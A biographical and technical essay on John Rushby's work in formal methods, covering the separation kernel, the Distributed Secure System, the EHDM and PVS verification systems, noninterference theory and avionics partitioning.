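# John Rushby: a career in formal methods and safety assurance

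## Early career in Britain and the separation kernel, 1968 to 1983

John Rushby is a British computer scientist who has worked since 1983 at SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, California, on ways to show that computer systems are secure and safe. His work uses formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying a computer system and analysing or proving its properties. The most demanding is formal verification, which proves that one formal description of a system is consistent with another, such as a design with its specification. A machine usually checks the proof. Both formal methods in general and formal verification in particular serve assurance, which means establishing justified confidence that a system does what its purpose requires and does not cause harm. On his home page, *John Rushby*, first written in the early 1990s, Rushby says the main value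 of formal methods is that they make it possible to build mathematical models whose properties a computer can analyse.

Rushby's first well-known contribution, in 1981, concerned the security kernel, a small trusted core of an operating system that enforces a security policy on all other software. Rushby thought that other components should enforce the policy instead. He proposed replacing the security kernel with a "separation kernel", which makes one shared processor behave like several isolated machines joined only by permitted channels.

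### Posts and dates

Rushby entered the University of Newcastle upon Tyne in 1968 and took a BSc in computer science in 1971. Newcastle had awarded its first degree in the subject only two years earlier (Rushby, 2011, *From DSS to MILS*). He stayed for doctoral study until 1974, then took his first job at the Atlas Computer Laboratory at Chilton, where he mostly programmed an FR80 microfilm recorder. The £200,000 machine drew pictures on a high-resolution tube for a camera mounted above it. It had 4,096 words of memory, and programmers could write for it only in assembler, the symbolic form of the processor's own instructions.

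In *FR80 Technical Papers*, Rushby recalls one long debugging session there. Programmers stepped through a program one instruction at a time and read the registers off a row of console lights. The readings made sense only if a bulb had blown, but the bulb-test switch showed every bulb working. Many hours later, they found that the switch tested only the bulbs and that the circuit driving one of them had failed.

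Rushby received his doctorate in 1977, while lecturing at Manchester University. His 400-page thesis, *LR(k) Sparse-Parsers and Their Optimization* (Rushby, 1977), deals with parsers, the parts of compilers that work out a program's grammatical structure. Many grammar rules, called "chain" productions, only replace one symbol with another and add nothing to the meaning. Rushby showed how to build parsers that skip those steps and so run faster.

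Rushby worked at Atlas from 1974 to 1975, though published accounts of these years disagree. The FR80 recollections give those dates, followed by Manchester from 1975 to 1979, and the laboratory's quarterly progress reports record his work from the third quarter of 1974 to the third quarter of 1975. The IT History Society's entry instead has him lecturing at Manchester from 1974 to 1975. That probably comes from a garbled sentence on the home page, which gives those years for Manchester and then gives two different spans, 1975 to 1979 and 1979 to 1982, for a single post at Newcastle.

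The evidence favours 1979 as the year Rushby returned to Newcastle. He gives the year as 1980 in *From DSS to MILS*, but as 1979 in his slides, *An Appreciation of Some of Brian Randell's Contributions To Computer Security*. The author's note to *A Distributed Secure System*, a 1983 article by Rushby and Randell, was written closest to the events and also supports 1979. It says he was at Manchester until 1978 and at Newcastle from 1979 to 1982, though his time at Manchester may have ended in 1979.

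### The trouble with trusted processes

A defence contract brought Rushby back to Newcastle. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a Ministry of Defence laboratory at Malvern, had developed an experimental packet-switched network with end-to-end encryption. Minicomputers controlled by a very small kernel did the encryption. RSRE wanted to know how to assure and certify such a system, so it funded a project at Newcastle under Peter Henderson. According to *Distributed Secure Systems* (Randell and Rushby, 2007), Rushby was the project's only research associate and made several long visits to American groups, including SRI, to learn how they modelled and verified security.

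Rushby's technical report of August 1981, *Verification of Secure Systems*, explains why the Americans wanted proofs. Since the 1960s "tiger teams" of experts, with no more privileges than an ordinary user, had been breaking into every operating system they tried. Repairing one large system after such an exercise took 10 to 15 person-years and over 250 changes, and testers then broke into the repaired version with less than a week of one person's effort. In 1972 the Anderson Panel, set up by the US Air Force, proposed a single isolated mechanism that would check every access to data and be small enough to analyse completely. The security kernel put that idea into practice. Surviving a set of attacks shows only that a kernel resists those attacks, so its builders wanted a mathematical proof.

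They usually had in mind the military multilevel policy, under which nobody may read a document classified above their clearance. A companion rule, the *-property, stops a program working at a high level from altering anything at a lower level, because the alteration could carry secrets down.

Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, shows how quickly ordinary work conflicts with this rule. One example is the spooler, the program that queues files for a shared printer. If the spooler and all its files have the highest classification, users with lower clearances cannot check the status of their own jobs. So designers classify each file at its owner's level and run the spooler at the highest level, where it can read them all. But then it cannot delete a file after printing it, because deletion alters something at a lower level. To get around this, designers declare the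 spooler a "trusted process" and exempt it from the rule.

Once a system contains such exemptions, a proof about the kernel is no longer enough to show that the system is secure. Someone must also verify the trusted processes, but nobody had stated what property to verify. The existing models allowed for trusted processes without giving criteria for when to trust one.

The ACCAT Guard, a worse case, passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one. Messages could go up freely, but a human officer had to review each one going down. The builders put the Guard on the kernel of KSOS, a secure operating system that permitted only upward flow. Half of the Guard's job, passing messages down, therefore had to be done by processes designed to get round the kernel. Rushby quotes the security researcher Carl Landwehr's remark that verifying these processes had taken "far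 more resources than originally planned".

Rushby thought it was a mistake to assume that the rule a whole system must satisfy at its boundary is also the right rule for every part inside it. He did not blame the designers of particular kernels. The requirements for a secure printer service, for instance, depend as much on its function as on the security policy. It must print the right classification on each header page and never mix parts of two jobs.

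### A kernel that only separates

Rushby's alternative starts with a design that has no kernel. Each user has a private computer, connected by its own line to a shared file server, and there are no other connections. Only the file server then needs to be trustworthy, and verifying it is manageable because it runs a single program. A printer server can be connected in the same way, with a special service that lets it request the deletion of files it has finished printing. The designer has to specify this service, but a concrete service between two known machines is easier to examine than general permission to violate the *-property.

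Rushby anticipated the objection that these components depend on one another, so nobody can study them in isolation. He replied that a conventional system contains the same dependencies, where they are harder to see. The comparison is fair, but it does not provide a method for proving that the separate properties add up to the policy for the whole system. Randell and Rushby conceded in 2007 that the early work had left this part "as an exercise for the reader".

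The worked example is an encrypting network front end, a box of the kind RSRE was building, which sits between a host computer and a network. Its "red" side handles readable data from the host, its "black" side handles the network, and a cryptographic device sits between them. The two sides must also exchange unencrypted packet headers, so a bypass runs around the cryptographic device. User data must never leave by the bypass, but the red software is too large to verify, so the designer adds a simple "censor" to the bypass that checks whether each item looks like a legitimate protocol exchange. Red software could still hide a little information in well-formed headers, but the censor can reduce the leakage to a tolerable rate.

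The multilevel models have no obvious way to express this requirement, which allows red and black to communicate but restricts the route. Four boxes and a few wires make the requirement clear, and the censor is the only software that has to be trusted.

Four separate computers would be wasteful for one small device, so Rushby uses a kernel with a narrower task. It gives each component a virtual machine, which he calls a "regime", and provides the permitted channels, so that the shared processor is indistinguishable to each component from a set of separate machines. The kernel contains no security policy, and the critical components need no special privileges from it. Verifiers can check the kernel without considering what the censor does, and can assume that the components are separate when they check the censor.

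RSRE already had such a kernel running, the Secure User Environment (SUE), on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It occupied about 5,000 words of memory, stack and data included. Its designers at Malvern kept it that small by leaving things out:

- Each regime has a fixed block of memory for good, so there is no paging.
- The kernel does no scheduling. A regime runs until it gives up the processor by calling an operation named SWAP.
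- Direct memory access, by which a device writes to memory without passing through the processor's protection hardware, is banned outright.
- Each device belongs permanently to one regime, and the kernel only passes its interrupts on.

Parts of this design suit only a machine with a single function. For example, a regime that never calls SWAP stops all the others from running. Rushby treated this as a reliability problem rather than a security problem because the whole machine serves that one function.

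The kernel, then, came before the theory. Rushby supplied the general idea, the name, and an account of what one would have to prove.

### Proof of separability

A verifier has to show that no information passes between regimes except along the permitted channels. Proving that there are no channels at all would be simpler, and Rushby found a way to reduce the problem to that one by "cutting the wires". In software, a channel is a shared object X that regime A writes and regime B reads. To cut the wire, the verifier replaces X with a new object X1 wherever A refers to it, and with another, X2, wherever B does. If A and B are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

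Rushby admitted that the argument might look specious, because he was drawing a conclusion about one system from a proof about another. He replied that the two systems differ only in the names of a few objects, so one can fully understand the consequences of the difference.

It remains to prove isolation. Suppose there are two regimes, RED and BLACK. For each, imagine the private machine it would have had to itself. An abstraction function, REDABS, takes the full state of the real machine and returns the corresponding state of RED's private machine; BLACKABS does the same for BLACK. Now let the real machine, in state s, carry out an operation op on behalf of RED. Two conditions must hold:

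1. REDABS(op(s)) = REDOP(REDABS(s)), where REDOP is an operation of RED's private machine. The active user sees exactly what a private machine would have done.
2. BLACKABS(op(s)) = BLACKABS(s). The inactive user sees no change.

Four more conditions cover devices, which can alter the machine's state and interrupt its sequence of instructions. The effect of a RED device's input on RED's state must depend only on that input and RED's previous state. Other regimes' devices must not affect RED's state. The output of RED's devices and the choice of the next operation to run for RED must depend only on RED's state.

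Information flow analysis, the established technique, wrongly rejects even the simplest operation of such a kernel. When RED calls SWAP, the kernel copies the processor's registers into RED's save area and reloads them from BLACK's. Information flow analysis labels each variable with its owner and requires an operation that RED invokes to touch only RED's variables. SWAP must also touch BLACK's, so it fails the analysis, although it is plainly harmless. It fails because the analysis uses only the labels on variables and ignores their values.

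SWAP causes no difficulty under Rushby's conditions. REDABS can read RED's registers from the processor while RED is running and from the save area while it is not. SWAP then changes where the register contents of RED's and BLACK's private machines are stored, but not the contents themselves.

Defenders of flow analysis proposed applying it to a high-level description in which each regime has its own registers, and then proving that the real kernel implements the description correctly. Rushby agreed that this was sound, but in practice people skipped the second step. For KSOS, the verifiers had given only "illustrative" proofs of the implementation. For a separation kernel, the first step would be close to a tautology, so nearly all the work would lie in the second. Flow analysis also did not address interrupt handling, which is most of what the SUE does.

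A companion paper, Rushby (1982), *Proof of Separability*, tries to justify the six conditions by deriving them from a definition of isolation that anyone would accept: what each user sees should depend only on that user's own input. Taken literally, this is too strict, because users on a time-shared machine can notice how long they wait, and the wait depends on the other users. Rushby therefore compares only the sequence of changes in the output and collapses repeats, so that 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 becomes 1, 2, 3. This is still too strict, because one user might crash the machine and cut another's output short. The final definition requires only that the two sequences agree for as long as both last.

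A kernel can meet all six conditions for a proof of separability and still leak information through timing, and one regime can still halt the others. Rushby held that timing channels are noisy and slow and that designers should deal with them by other means.

The derivation also has a gap, which Rushby acknowledges in the paper. It works only for a machine that receives all its input at the start, whereas real machines take input as they run. Rushby could find no equally simple definition of isolation for real machines from which to derive the conditions. His conditions for the realistic model are therefore asserted rather than proved, though their similarity to the ones he had proved makes them persuasive.

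Finally, the method covers only complete isolation, but nearly every useful system needs some communication. Besides cutting the wires, Rushby suggested dropping the second condition for a named operation, such as a WRITE from RED to BLACK, but he called this approach ad hoc. He looked for a firmer basis in new work by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, from which the theory of noninterference later developed. At that point he was still working towards verifying the complete SUE.

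### The Distributed Secure System

The network of separate machines in the 1981 paper was conceptual and simulated by the kernel, but Newcastle soon had a real one. Brian Randell, a professor there, led a long-running programme on reliable computing. His group's software, the Newcastle Connection, joined several Unix computers so that they looked to their users like one, without any change to Unix itself. Rushby and Randell saw that they could build the conceptual design directly, using real machines where they were affordable and simulated ones elsewhere.

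Rushby and Randell wanted a general-purpose system for users at several security levels. They reported that general-purpose operating systems built on security kernels ran three to ten times slower than ordinary ones and often lagged many versions behind. Their design leaves the Unix machines unmodified and untrusted, and separates activities in four ways.

The separation is physical where each Unix machine serves one security level. On the shared network it is cryptographic. A small trusted unit between each machine and the cable encrypts all traffic with a key for that machine's level, so a message delivered to the wrong level fails its checksum. Inside these units the separation is logical, with a separation kernel that lets several functions share one cheap processor. The separation is temporal when a machine changes level, because a trusted program wipes its memory and disk in between.

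The encryption must prevent leaks even if the computer sending the messages has been subverted. A corrupt host could signal 01101 to someone tapping the cable by sending the blocks XYYXY. Simple encryption might turn these into PQQPQ, which preserves the pattern, so the eavesdropper could read the signal without breaking the cipher. The trusted units therefore chain the blocks together, so that the encrypted form of each depends on all those before it. They also begin every message with a fresh random block and send everything in units of one fixed size. A host can still signal by its choice of whom to write to and when. Dummy messages obscure that signal but use network capacity, and Rushby and Randell left each installation to decide how to balance the two.

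Moving files upwards, from Secret to Top Secret, is difficult because the sender needs confirmation that a file has arrived, and an acknowledgement would itself send information downwards. Files therefore pass through a trusted intermediary. A Secret user publishes a file to a secure store, and a Top Secret user fetches a copy. To keep the trusted part small, the files sit on an ordinary, untrusted Unix machine, and a trusted manager in front of it attaches a checksum to each file.

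A corrupt Top Secret machine could still send the storage machine a message by requesting files in an order that spells it out, with one file for each letter. The storage machine can send out only files, and the checksums let the manager detect any alteration to them, so it could not pass the message on by changing a file. It could, however, leak information by choosing which old version of a file to return. The manager keeps a record of recent versions for about five minutes, which slows this leak to a rate the designers thought they could ignore.

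RSRE took up the design as a technology demonstrator, the first information technology project in a programme that usually covered tanks or ships. Neither author took part, and Rushby had left for SRI. An emulation ran in 1985. The full system received a security rating in 1993, one level below its target, and went to trial at three sites in 1994. Randell and Rushby report that one trial first failed because of faulty encryption keys, and that on the second attempt its users judged the system unreliable and too slow for regular work. Another trial failed when the system missed key packets under heavy load. The Treasury then abandoned the third.

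Randell and Rushby, who are hardly neutral judges, call this "a disappointing failure". They blame the technology of the time and British development and management practice, but remain confident in the ideas. The faults they list do involve keys, networking and speed, and nobody seems to have reported a breach of separation. But the 1983 article had claimed speed as one of the design's chief advantages, and the fixes would have required "significant reengineering of the DSS kernel". The ideas were later used in the United States, through an approach to secure systems called MILS.

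## Machine-checked proof at SRI and the PVS system, from 1983

Proofs about real kernels are long and detailed, and people make mistakes in them. SRI's Computer Science Laboratory, which Rushby joined in 1983, was building programs to check such proofs. It had also worked since 1961 on fault tolerance, the design of computers that keep running when parts of them fail. Goldberg, in *A History of Research in Fault Tolerant Computing at SRI International*, recalls that almost every member of the laboratory was involved in this research at some point.

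Rushby started as a computer scientist, then became a senior computer scientist and a program manager. From 1986 to 1990 he was the laboratory's acting director. On his home page, he writes that Mark Moriconi took over as director in 1991 "to my relief". Rushby then led the programme in formal methods and dependable systems. According to the IT History Society, his group built a series of verification systems and applied them to computer security, hardware design and fault-tolerant systems.

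### EHDM

The laboratory's verification system in the 1980s was EHDM, an enhanced version of SRI's Hierarchical Development Methodology of the 1970s. Michael Melliar-Smith, Richard Schwartz and Robert Shostak conceived EHDM, and it first ran in 1984. Rushby was one of nine people who worked on the early versions. Melliar-Smith and Rushby gave a three-page account of the system in *The Enhanced HDM System for Specification and Verification* (1985).

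*An Introduction to Formal Specification and Verification Using EHDM* (Rushby, von Henke and Owre, 1991) teaches the system with a small theory of families. The user declares a type "person" and functions that give each person's mother and father, then writes axioms, including that everyone's mother is their parent and that the mother of one's parent is one's grandmother. One theorem to prove is that everybody has a grandmother.

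To prove the theorem, the user lists the facts the proof needs and the values to put into them. For example, the user could cite the first axiom for a person x, and the second for x and x's mother. EHDM then checks whether the theorem follows. The check is not interactive, so a user whose proof fails has to edit the list and run the check again.

EHDM's proof checker used a decision procedure, devised by Shostak, that covered linear arithmetic. A decision procedure is an algorithm that settles every question of a given logical kind without human guidance, so users did not have to justify steps such as "if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x + 1 > z". Another tool traced each theorem back through its dependencies, checked for circular arguments and unproved lemmas, and listed the assumptions that remained.

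### Checking a published proof

EHDM's best-known use was on an algorithm for synchronizing the clocks of flight-control computers. Regulators want the chance of a catastrophic failure in a passenger aircraft's flight-control system to be below one in a billion per hour. No single computer is that reliable, so designers install several and have them vote. If their clocks are not synchronized, the computers read the sensors at slightly different moments and can reach different decisions. On Flight 44 of the AFTI-F16, an experimental aircraft with three unsynchronized computers, each computer declared the others failed, although no hardware had failed. The aircraft returned using only one of them.

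Synchronizing the clocks is difficult because a faulty clock can give different readings to different computers. Suppose computer A's clock shows 2:00 and computer C's shows 2:01, and both are good. B's faulty clock shows 1:58 to A and 2:03 to C. A sees one clock slightly ahead and another further behind, so it sets its own back. C sees the reverse and sets its own forward, which moves the two good clocks further apart.

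Leslie Lamport and Melliar-Smith published a solution, the Interactive Convergence Algorithm, in 1985. At regular intervals, each computer measures the difference between its own clock and every other clock. It replaces any difference larger than a limit Δ with zero, averages the results and adjusts its clock by the average.

A simplified argument shows why this works. Let δ be the largest permitted gap between good clocks, and ε the largest error in reading the difference between two of them. Two good computers' estimates of a third good clock can differ by at most 2ε. Their estimates of a faulty clock can differ by up to 2Δ + δ, because it can show each of them a value Δ away from that computer's own. With n clocks, m of them faulty, the two averages can therefore differ by at most

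[(n − m) × 2ε + m(δ + 2Δ)] / n.

This must be no more than δ. The limit Δ must also be at least δ + ε, or the computers would discard readings from good clocks. Together these conditions imply n > 3m, so tolerating one faulty clock requires at least four clocks.

The argument assumes that every computer adjusts its clock instantly and at the same moment, and ignores drift between adjustments. Lamport and Melliar-Smith's full proof deals with these complications. Rushby and his SRI colleague Friedrich von Henke wanted to build hardware for the algorithm, so they needed to know exactly what the proof assumed. After studying it for several days, they still could not convince themselves of all the details, and in 1988 they began to check the proof with EHDM.

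Only one of the proof's five lemmas turned out to be sound, as Rushby and von Henke report in *Formal Verification of Algorithms for Critical Systems* (1993). The others were false or had some other flaw, and the main induction was wrong too. The induction had to show that if good clocks are less than δ apart in one period, they are less than δ apart in the next. But the proof used approximate inequalities to simplify the calculations, so it showed only that the gap would be approximately less than δ, which was too weak to support the following step.

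*Formal Verification of a Fault Tolerant Clock Synchronization Algorithm* (Rushby and von Henke, 1989), the original report on the work, connects two of the false lemmas with the interval over which a clock must keep good time. A third lemma was false and needlessly general. The approximations caused the flaw in the fourth, and removing them simplified the whole analysis.

The algorithm still worked, but under slightly different assumptions and limits on its parameters. Those changes mattered to anyone building it, because the assumptions specify the hardware. Rushby and von Henke credited Lamport and Melliar-Smith with the substance of all the arguments and said that their own corrections "merely dot the i's and cross some important t's". As far as they knew, no reader had reported the errors since publication. They believed the algorithm was correct because "arguing with the theorem prover"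 had made them understand it. They considered their revised proof, written for human readers, a main result of the work.

Their own version contained a mistake too. Bill Young of Computational Logic, a company in the same NASA programme, repeated the verification with a different prover and found that their definition of a good clock excluded a perfect one. The definition required the error to be strictly less than a bound that is zero for a clock with no drift. The proof was valid, but a machine check of a proof cannot establish that the specification matches what its writers intended.

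The first verification took one person a little over a month, and the developed version needed nearly 200 proofs, more than half of them about background mathematics such as the properties of sums. Later changes took much less effort. The published proof assumed that all clocks start with a correction of zero, which was inconvenient for hardware designers. Rushby and von Henke deleted the assumption, reran the proofs in about ten minutes, and found that only a few internal lemmas needed adjusting. Rushby (1994) took a few days to extend the result to a wider range of faults.

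### How PVS works

The clock proof also exposed EHDM's weaknesses. One step took a day, 13 intermediate lemmas and five pages because it involved multiplying and dividing variables, which EHDM could not yet handle automatically. After a colleague, David Cyrluk, added methods for such arithmetic, the same step took two lemmas and less than an hour. Rushby and von Henke concluded that people should direct a proof and leave the routine calculation to the machine. They also wanted a prover to help find errors quickly, since most statements that people try to prove are false at first. When a fully automatic prover fails to find a proof, its user cannot tell whether the theorem is false or the search was too weak.

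PVS, the Prototype Verification System, grew out of this experience. Owre, Rushby and colleagues say in *Formal Verification for Fault-Tolerant Architectures* (1995) that it began in 1991 as a lightweight prototype for the next version of EHDM. Shankar, in *Abstraction Engineering with the Prototype Verification System (PVS)* (2023), dates the start to around 1990 and the public release to 1993. He says the aim was to take theorem proving "out of the priesthood", and Rushby called the system the "People's Verification System".

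PVS uses higher-order logic, in which functions can take other functions as arguments and statements can range over all functions of a given kind. Mathematicians routinely do this informally. The sum f(1) + … + f(n), for example, depends on the function f as well as on n. The logic is also typed, so every expression belongs to a type, such as the integers, and the typechecker looks for expressions that use types wrongly.

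The most distinctive types are predicate subtypes, which consist of the members of a type that satisfy some condition. Division shows how they work. PVS defines the nonzero real numbers as

nzreal = {r: real | r ≠ 0}

and declares that division takes a real number and a member of nzreal. Suppose a user then writes the conjecture

x ≠ y implies (x + y)/(x − y) ≠ 0.

The divisor, x − y, is a real number, but division requires a nonzero one. PVS therefore generates a proof obligation, a small theorem that must hold for the formula to make sense:

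for all real x and y, x ≠ y implies x − y ≠ 0.

This obligation is true, and the prover proves it automatically, but the proof establishes only that the formula has a meaning. The conjecture itself is false, since x = 1 and y = −1 give zero.

Obligations that nobody can prove often reveal mistakes. If a user declares the squaring function to be one-to-one on the integers, PVS generates the obligation that i² = j² implies i = j, which is false when i is 2 and j is −2. A designer can apply the same mechanism to a whole system by defining a subtype that contains only its safe states and declaring that every operation returns a member of that subtype. PVS then generates the obligations needed to show that no operation leads from a safe state to an unsafe one.

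Proofs in PVS are interactive. PVS displays the current goal, the user types a command, and PVS either completes the goal or replaces it with simpler ones. *A Tutorial Introduction to PVS* (Crow, Owre and colleagues, 1995) demonstrates this with an electronic phone book, modelled as a function from names to numbers. To test the specification, the tutorial states that looking up a name after adding it with a number returns that number. The single command "grind" proves this by expanding the definitions, simplifying the logic and applying decision procedures for equality and linear arithmetic. In a harder proof, the user chooses the important steps and leaves the rest to commands like this one. Users can also combine commands into reusable "strategies".

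### Expressiveness, automation and trust

In the early 1990s, the most automatic provers tended to have the most restrictive languages. The Boyer-Moore prover, which Young used for the clock algorithm, was very powerful, but its logic had no types and no way to write "for all" or "there exists". The specification language Z was more expressive and pleasant to read, but it lacked mechanical support for proofs as hard as that of the clock algorithm. The designers of PVS wanted both an expressive language and powerful automation, and they largely achieved this by letting the typechecker use the theorem prover.

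The drawback is that typechecking in PVS is undecidable. No algorithm can determine for every specification whether it is well typed, because the answer may depend on an arbitrarily hard theorem. The prover usually proves the resulting obligations automatically, but the user has to deal with the rest.

Obligations can also become repetitive. PVS initially treats the sum of two natural numbers only as an integer, so it generates an obligation wherever the sum has to be a natural number. Users can avoid this by declaring a judgement that such sums are always natural numbers. They prove it once, and the typechecker then reuses it.

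A more serious objection is that users have to trust all the code in PVS's decision procedures, which are large programs that return an answer without a detailed proof that a small program could check. In some other provers, such as HOL Light and Coq, the search for a proof can use complicated code, but every theorem must pass through a small core that checks each elementary step. A bug outside the core can make a proof fail, but it cannot make a false theorem pass. A contributor to *PVS GPLed*, a thread on the forum of the Mizar prover, put HOL Light's core at 669 lines and reckoned that it might contain 1.3 bugs, at a typical commercial rate of two per thousand lines.

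The objection is sound, but a small core does not guarantee correctness either, and HOL Light, Isabelle and Coq have all had versions with logical faults. How much the objection matters depends on the use. Rushby and colleagues wrote of EHDM that a verification system is "an implacable skeptic" rather than an oracle, and that its purpose is to help users convince themselves and others. This answers the objection well for the clock algorithm, where the work produced an argument that people can read and check. It is a weaker answer for a microprocessor, where the reasoning is simple but so long that few people will ever read it, and confidence depends mainly on the software.

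### Authorship, use and awards

The IT History Society calls Rushby the developer of PVS, but Rushby says that his colleagues Sam Owre and Natarajan Shankar "primarily constructed" it. His account deserves more weight, particularly since it reduces his own share. But besides managing the project, he carried out many of the verifications that determined what the new system had to do, and he co-wrote the main papers on its design. The 1991 EHDM tutorial also names Owre, Rushby and Shankar as the people then developing a revised language and a new implementation, with help from Cyrluk and Steven Phillips.

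PVS was easier to obtain than EHDM, whose distribution the US government controlled. SRI offered PVS free under licence, and by 1995 about a dozen sites were using it seriously. In one early industrial project, SRI and Collins Commercial Avionics applied it to selected instructions of an aircraft processor with 500,000 transistors. They found errors that the engineers had planted as a test and some that nobody had known about. Later users applied PVS to floating-point hardware and to a separation kernel for the US Naval Research Laboratory.

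NASA's Langley Research Center has been the most important user. In 1989 it began a programme to verify a model computing platform for flight control, with about three full-time staff of its own and about one at SRI. NASA Langley's *Theorem Proving Research Sponsored by NASA* describes PVS as a key component of several of its verification projects. Langley's formal methods group and other PVS users maintain a large library of PVS theories covering basic mathematics, air traffic systems and fault-tolerant protocols. The group has also published add-on tools, including an extension for using PVS in the editor Visual Studio Code.

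A note added in 2024 to the tutorial for EHDM, PVS's predecessor, says that EHDM is no longer available but that PVS "is actively developed and supported". That year, NASA Langley researchers published several papers using PVS, including work on the safety of autonomous drones. PVS very likely remained in use in 2025 and 2026, though this evidence extends only to 2024.

Rushby has also used PVS outside engineering. *Mechanized Analysis of Anselm's Modal Ontological Argument*, published online in 2020, uses it to examine a medieval argument for the existence of God.

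Owre, Rushby and Shankar have received two awards for PVS. The first, with a prize of $10,000, came from the Computer-Aided Verification (CAV) conference in July 2012. CAV (2012) praised the system's "early emphasis on integrated decision procedures and user friendliness" and said that PVS had therefore "significantly accelerated the application of proof assistants to real-world verification problems". It also credited the three with favouring speed and usability "at a time when most others focused dogmatically on soundness". Advocates of small proof-checking cores object to the choice that CAV praised.

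"PVS: A Prototype Verification System", which the three presented at the Conference on Automated Deduction (CADE) in 1992, won the conference's Skolem Award for papers that have passed the test of time in July 2021. On its *Skolem Award* page, CADE recognizes the design of PVS as "a bridge between automated and interactive reasoning" and its effect on deductive verification.

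## Separation applied to aircraft and secure systems, 1992 to 2019

While his colleagues were building PVS, Rushby returned to a problem that his separation kernel had left open. "Cutting the wires" was supposed to show that two components communicated only through their permitted channel. In 1989 Jeremy Jacob pointed out that the permitted channel can also carry unwanted messages, which the analysis misses because the verifier has cut that channel. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, accepted that the method was flawed and found a better foundation in noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer had introduced in 1982. One user is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does affects what the second can observe.

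### Noninterference

Rushby models a computer as a machine that starts in a state s0 and carries out a sequence of actions, α. Each action belongs to a "domain", such as a user or a component, and a policy lists which domains may interfere with which. The function purge(α, v) deletes from α every action by a domain that may not interfere with v. The system is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a by v,

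output(run(s0, α), a) = output(run(s0, purge(α, v)), a).

Here "run" gives the state the machine reaches, and "output" gives what v sees when it performs a. In effect, v uses the action a as an experiment to try to find out what others have been doing. In a secure system, the experiment has the same result whether or not the forbidden actions took place.

Nobody can check every possible sequence, so Rushby used an "unwinding theorem", which reduces the definition to three conditions on single steps:

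1. If two states look the same to v, an action by v produces the same output in both.
2. If two states look the same to v, they still look the same to v after any one action in both.
3. An action by a domain that may not interfere with v leaves the state looking the same to v.

The third is a more general form of Rushby's 1981 condition that the inactive user sees no change.

This definition fails for the encrypting front end of 1981, in which data from the red side may reach the black side only through the cryptographic device or the bypass. In its simplest form, the policy lets A interfere with B and B with C, but forbids A to interfere with C directly. The purge for C deletes all of A's actions, so C must receive what it would have received if A had done nothing, even though everything C is meant to receive comes from A. The definition therefore accepts only systems in which B consists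 of two unconnected halves, one receiving from A and the other sending to C. Permitting A to interfere with C would not solve the problem, because A could then communicate with C directly.

Such a policy is "intransitive" because it can allow information to flow from A to B and from B to C without allowing it to flow directly from A to C. Rushby proved that every transitive policy is equivalent to some military-style multilevel policy, which explains why the multilevel models could not express the front end's requirement.

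Thomas Haigh and William Young had already proposed a different purge, which deletes an action by A only if B does not act afterwards. If B does act, it may have passed on information from A, so A's action stays. Rushby adopted their definition but argued that their unwinding theorem was incorrect. In his version, the theorem's second condition applies only when the two states also look the same to the domain performing the action. Several earlier attempts at this theory had gone wrong, so he checked the proof with EHDM.

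The definition still had a weakness, which Ron van der Meyden, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, identified in 2007. Suppose two secret sources, H1 and H2, each have a downgrader, D1 and D2 respectively, that controls what is released to a public user. H1 acts, then H2, then both downgraders. The purge keeps all four actions in order, because a downgrader acts after each source, so the definition allows the public user to learn that H1 acted before H2. But each downgrader receives information only from its own source, so neither could have passed on the order.

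Van der Meyden's alternative, TA-security, tracks the maximum information each domain may have. When one domain acts, another can receive at most the fact that the action occurred and the information the first domain was allowed to have. Van der Meyden (2007) reports in *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* that TA-security is strictly stronger than the definition Rushby used.

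The criticism left Rushby's proof method intact. Rushby had shown that his conditions guarantee his definition, but not that every system satisfying the definition can meet them. Van der Meyden (2015) proved that a system can meet the conditions if and only if it is TA-secure. Anyone who had verified a kernel by Rushby's conditions had therefore already proved this stronger property. Both definitions assume a fixed policy. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2016) extended the theory to policies that change while the system runs.

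### Many functions on one computer

Aircraft designers had a similar problem, but they needed to contain faults rather than secrets. In the "federated" designs of the 1990s, each automatic function, such as the autopilot or the flight management system, had its own computer, usually with several copies in case one failed. The functions shared little except data, so a fault in one rarely spread to another.

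The arrangement was expensive. Rushby wrote in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999) that the major functions of a large airliner could use as many as 50 processors, and that a single faulty one might be enough to prevent takeoff. The arrangement also had a safety drawback. The autothrottle managed engine thrust and the autopilot managed pitch, but no higher function coordinated them, even though a change in thrust affects pitch and vice versa. Rushby traced many of the confusing modes that pilots faced to this division.

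Integrated modular avionics puts several functions on a shared, fault-tolerant computer system. For example, a program that shows advisory messages to the pilot might share a processor with the autopilot. If the message program writes past the end of its storage, it may overwrite the autopilot's data. Rushby reports that the Phobos 1 spacecraft was lost in this way, when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a flight-control function. The message program may also get stuck in a loop and keep using the processor when the autopilot should be running.

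These possibilities affect certification, a regulator's formal acceptance that an aircraft is safe enough to use. DO-178B, the guideline for airborne software at the time, based the required level of assurance on the consequences of failure. Level A, the highest, was for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. If the message program can disturb the autopilot, it needs Level A assurance too, which discourages designers from including it even where it would improve safety. Partitioning keeps programs on shared computers apart so that a fault in one cannot disturb another. Each program then needs only the level of assurance that the consequences of its own failure require.

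Rushby argued against letting Level A programs share a computer without partitioning. He reasoned that it is much harder to show that a program has no unintended effects than to show that it performs its function, and that sharing creates paths for such effects that nobody considered when assessing each program alone.

### The 1999 partitioning report

Rushby wrote the report for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under its "Gold Standard", a partitioned system should contain faults as well as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and dedicated lines carry all communication. This is the idea behind the 1981 kernel, applied to fault containment instead of secrecy.

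But a software developer cannot test a program on an imaginary machine. Engineers at Collins suggested an alternative standard, under which software in one partition must not affect the behaviour or performance of software in the others. Developers can then test a program on the real computer with the other partitions empty and expect the same results when they are full. Real functions exchange data, though, so the alternative standard needs some way to allow for intended effects. The original standard avoids this difficulty because it includes the lines that carry data between partitions.

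**Partitioning in space** prevents one program from changing another's software or data, or commanding another's devices. The usual mechanism is a memory management unit, hardware that checks or translates every memory address a program uses. A small kernel sets the unit's tables. These units are far more complicated than partitioning requires, since a fixed allocation of memory would be enough. Radiation can also flip a bit in the tables and direct one program's writes into another's memory.

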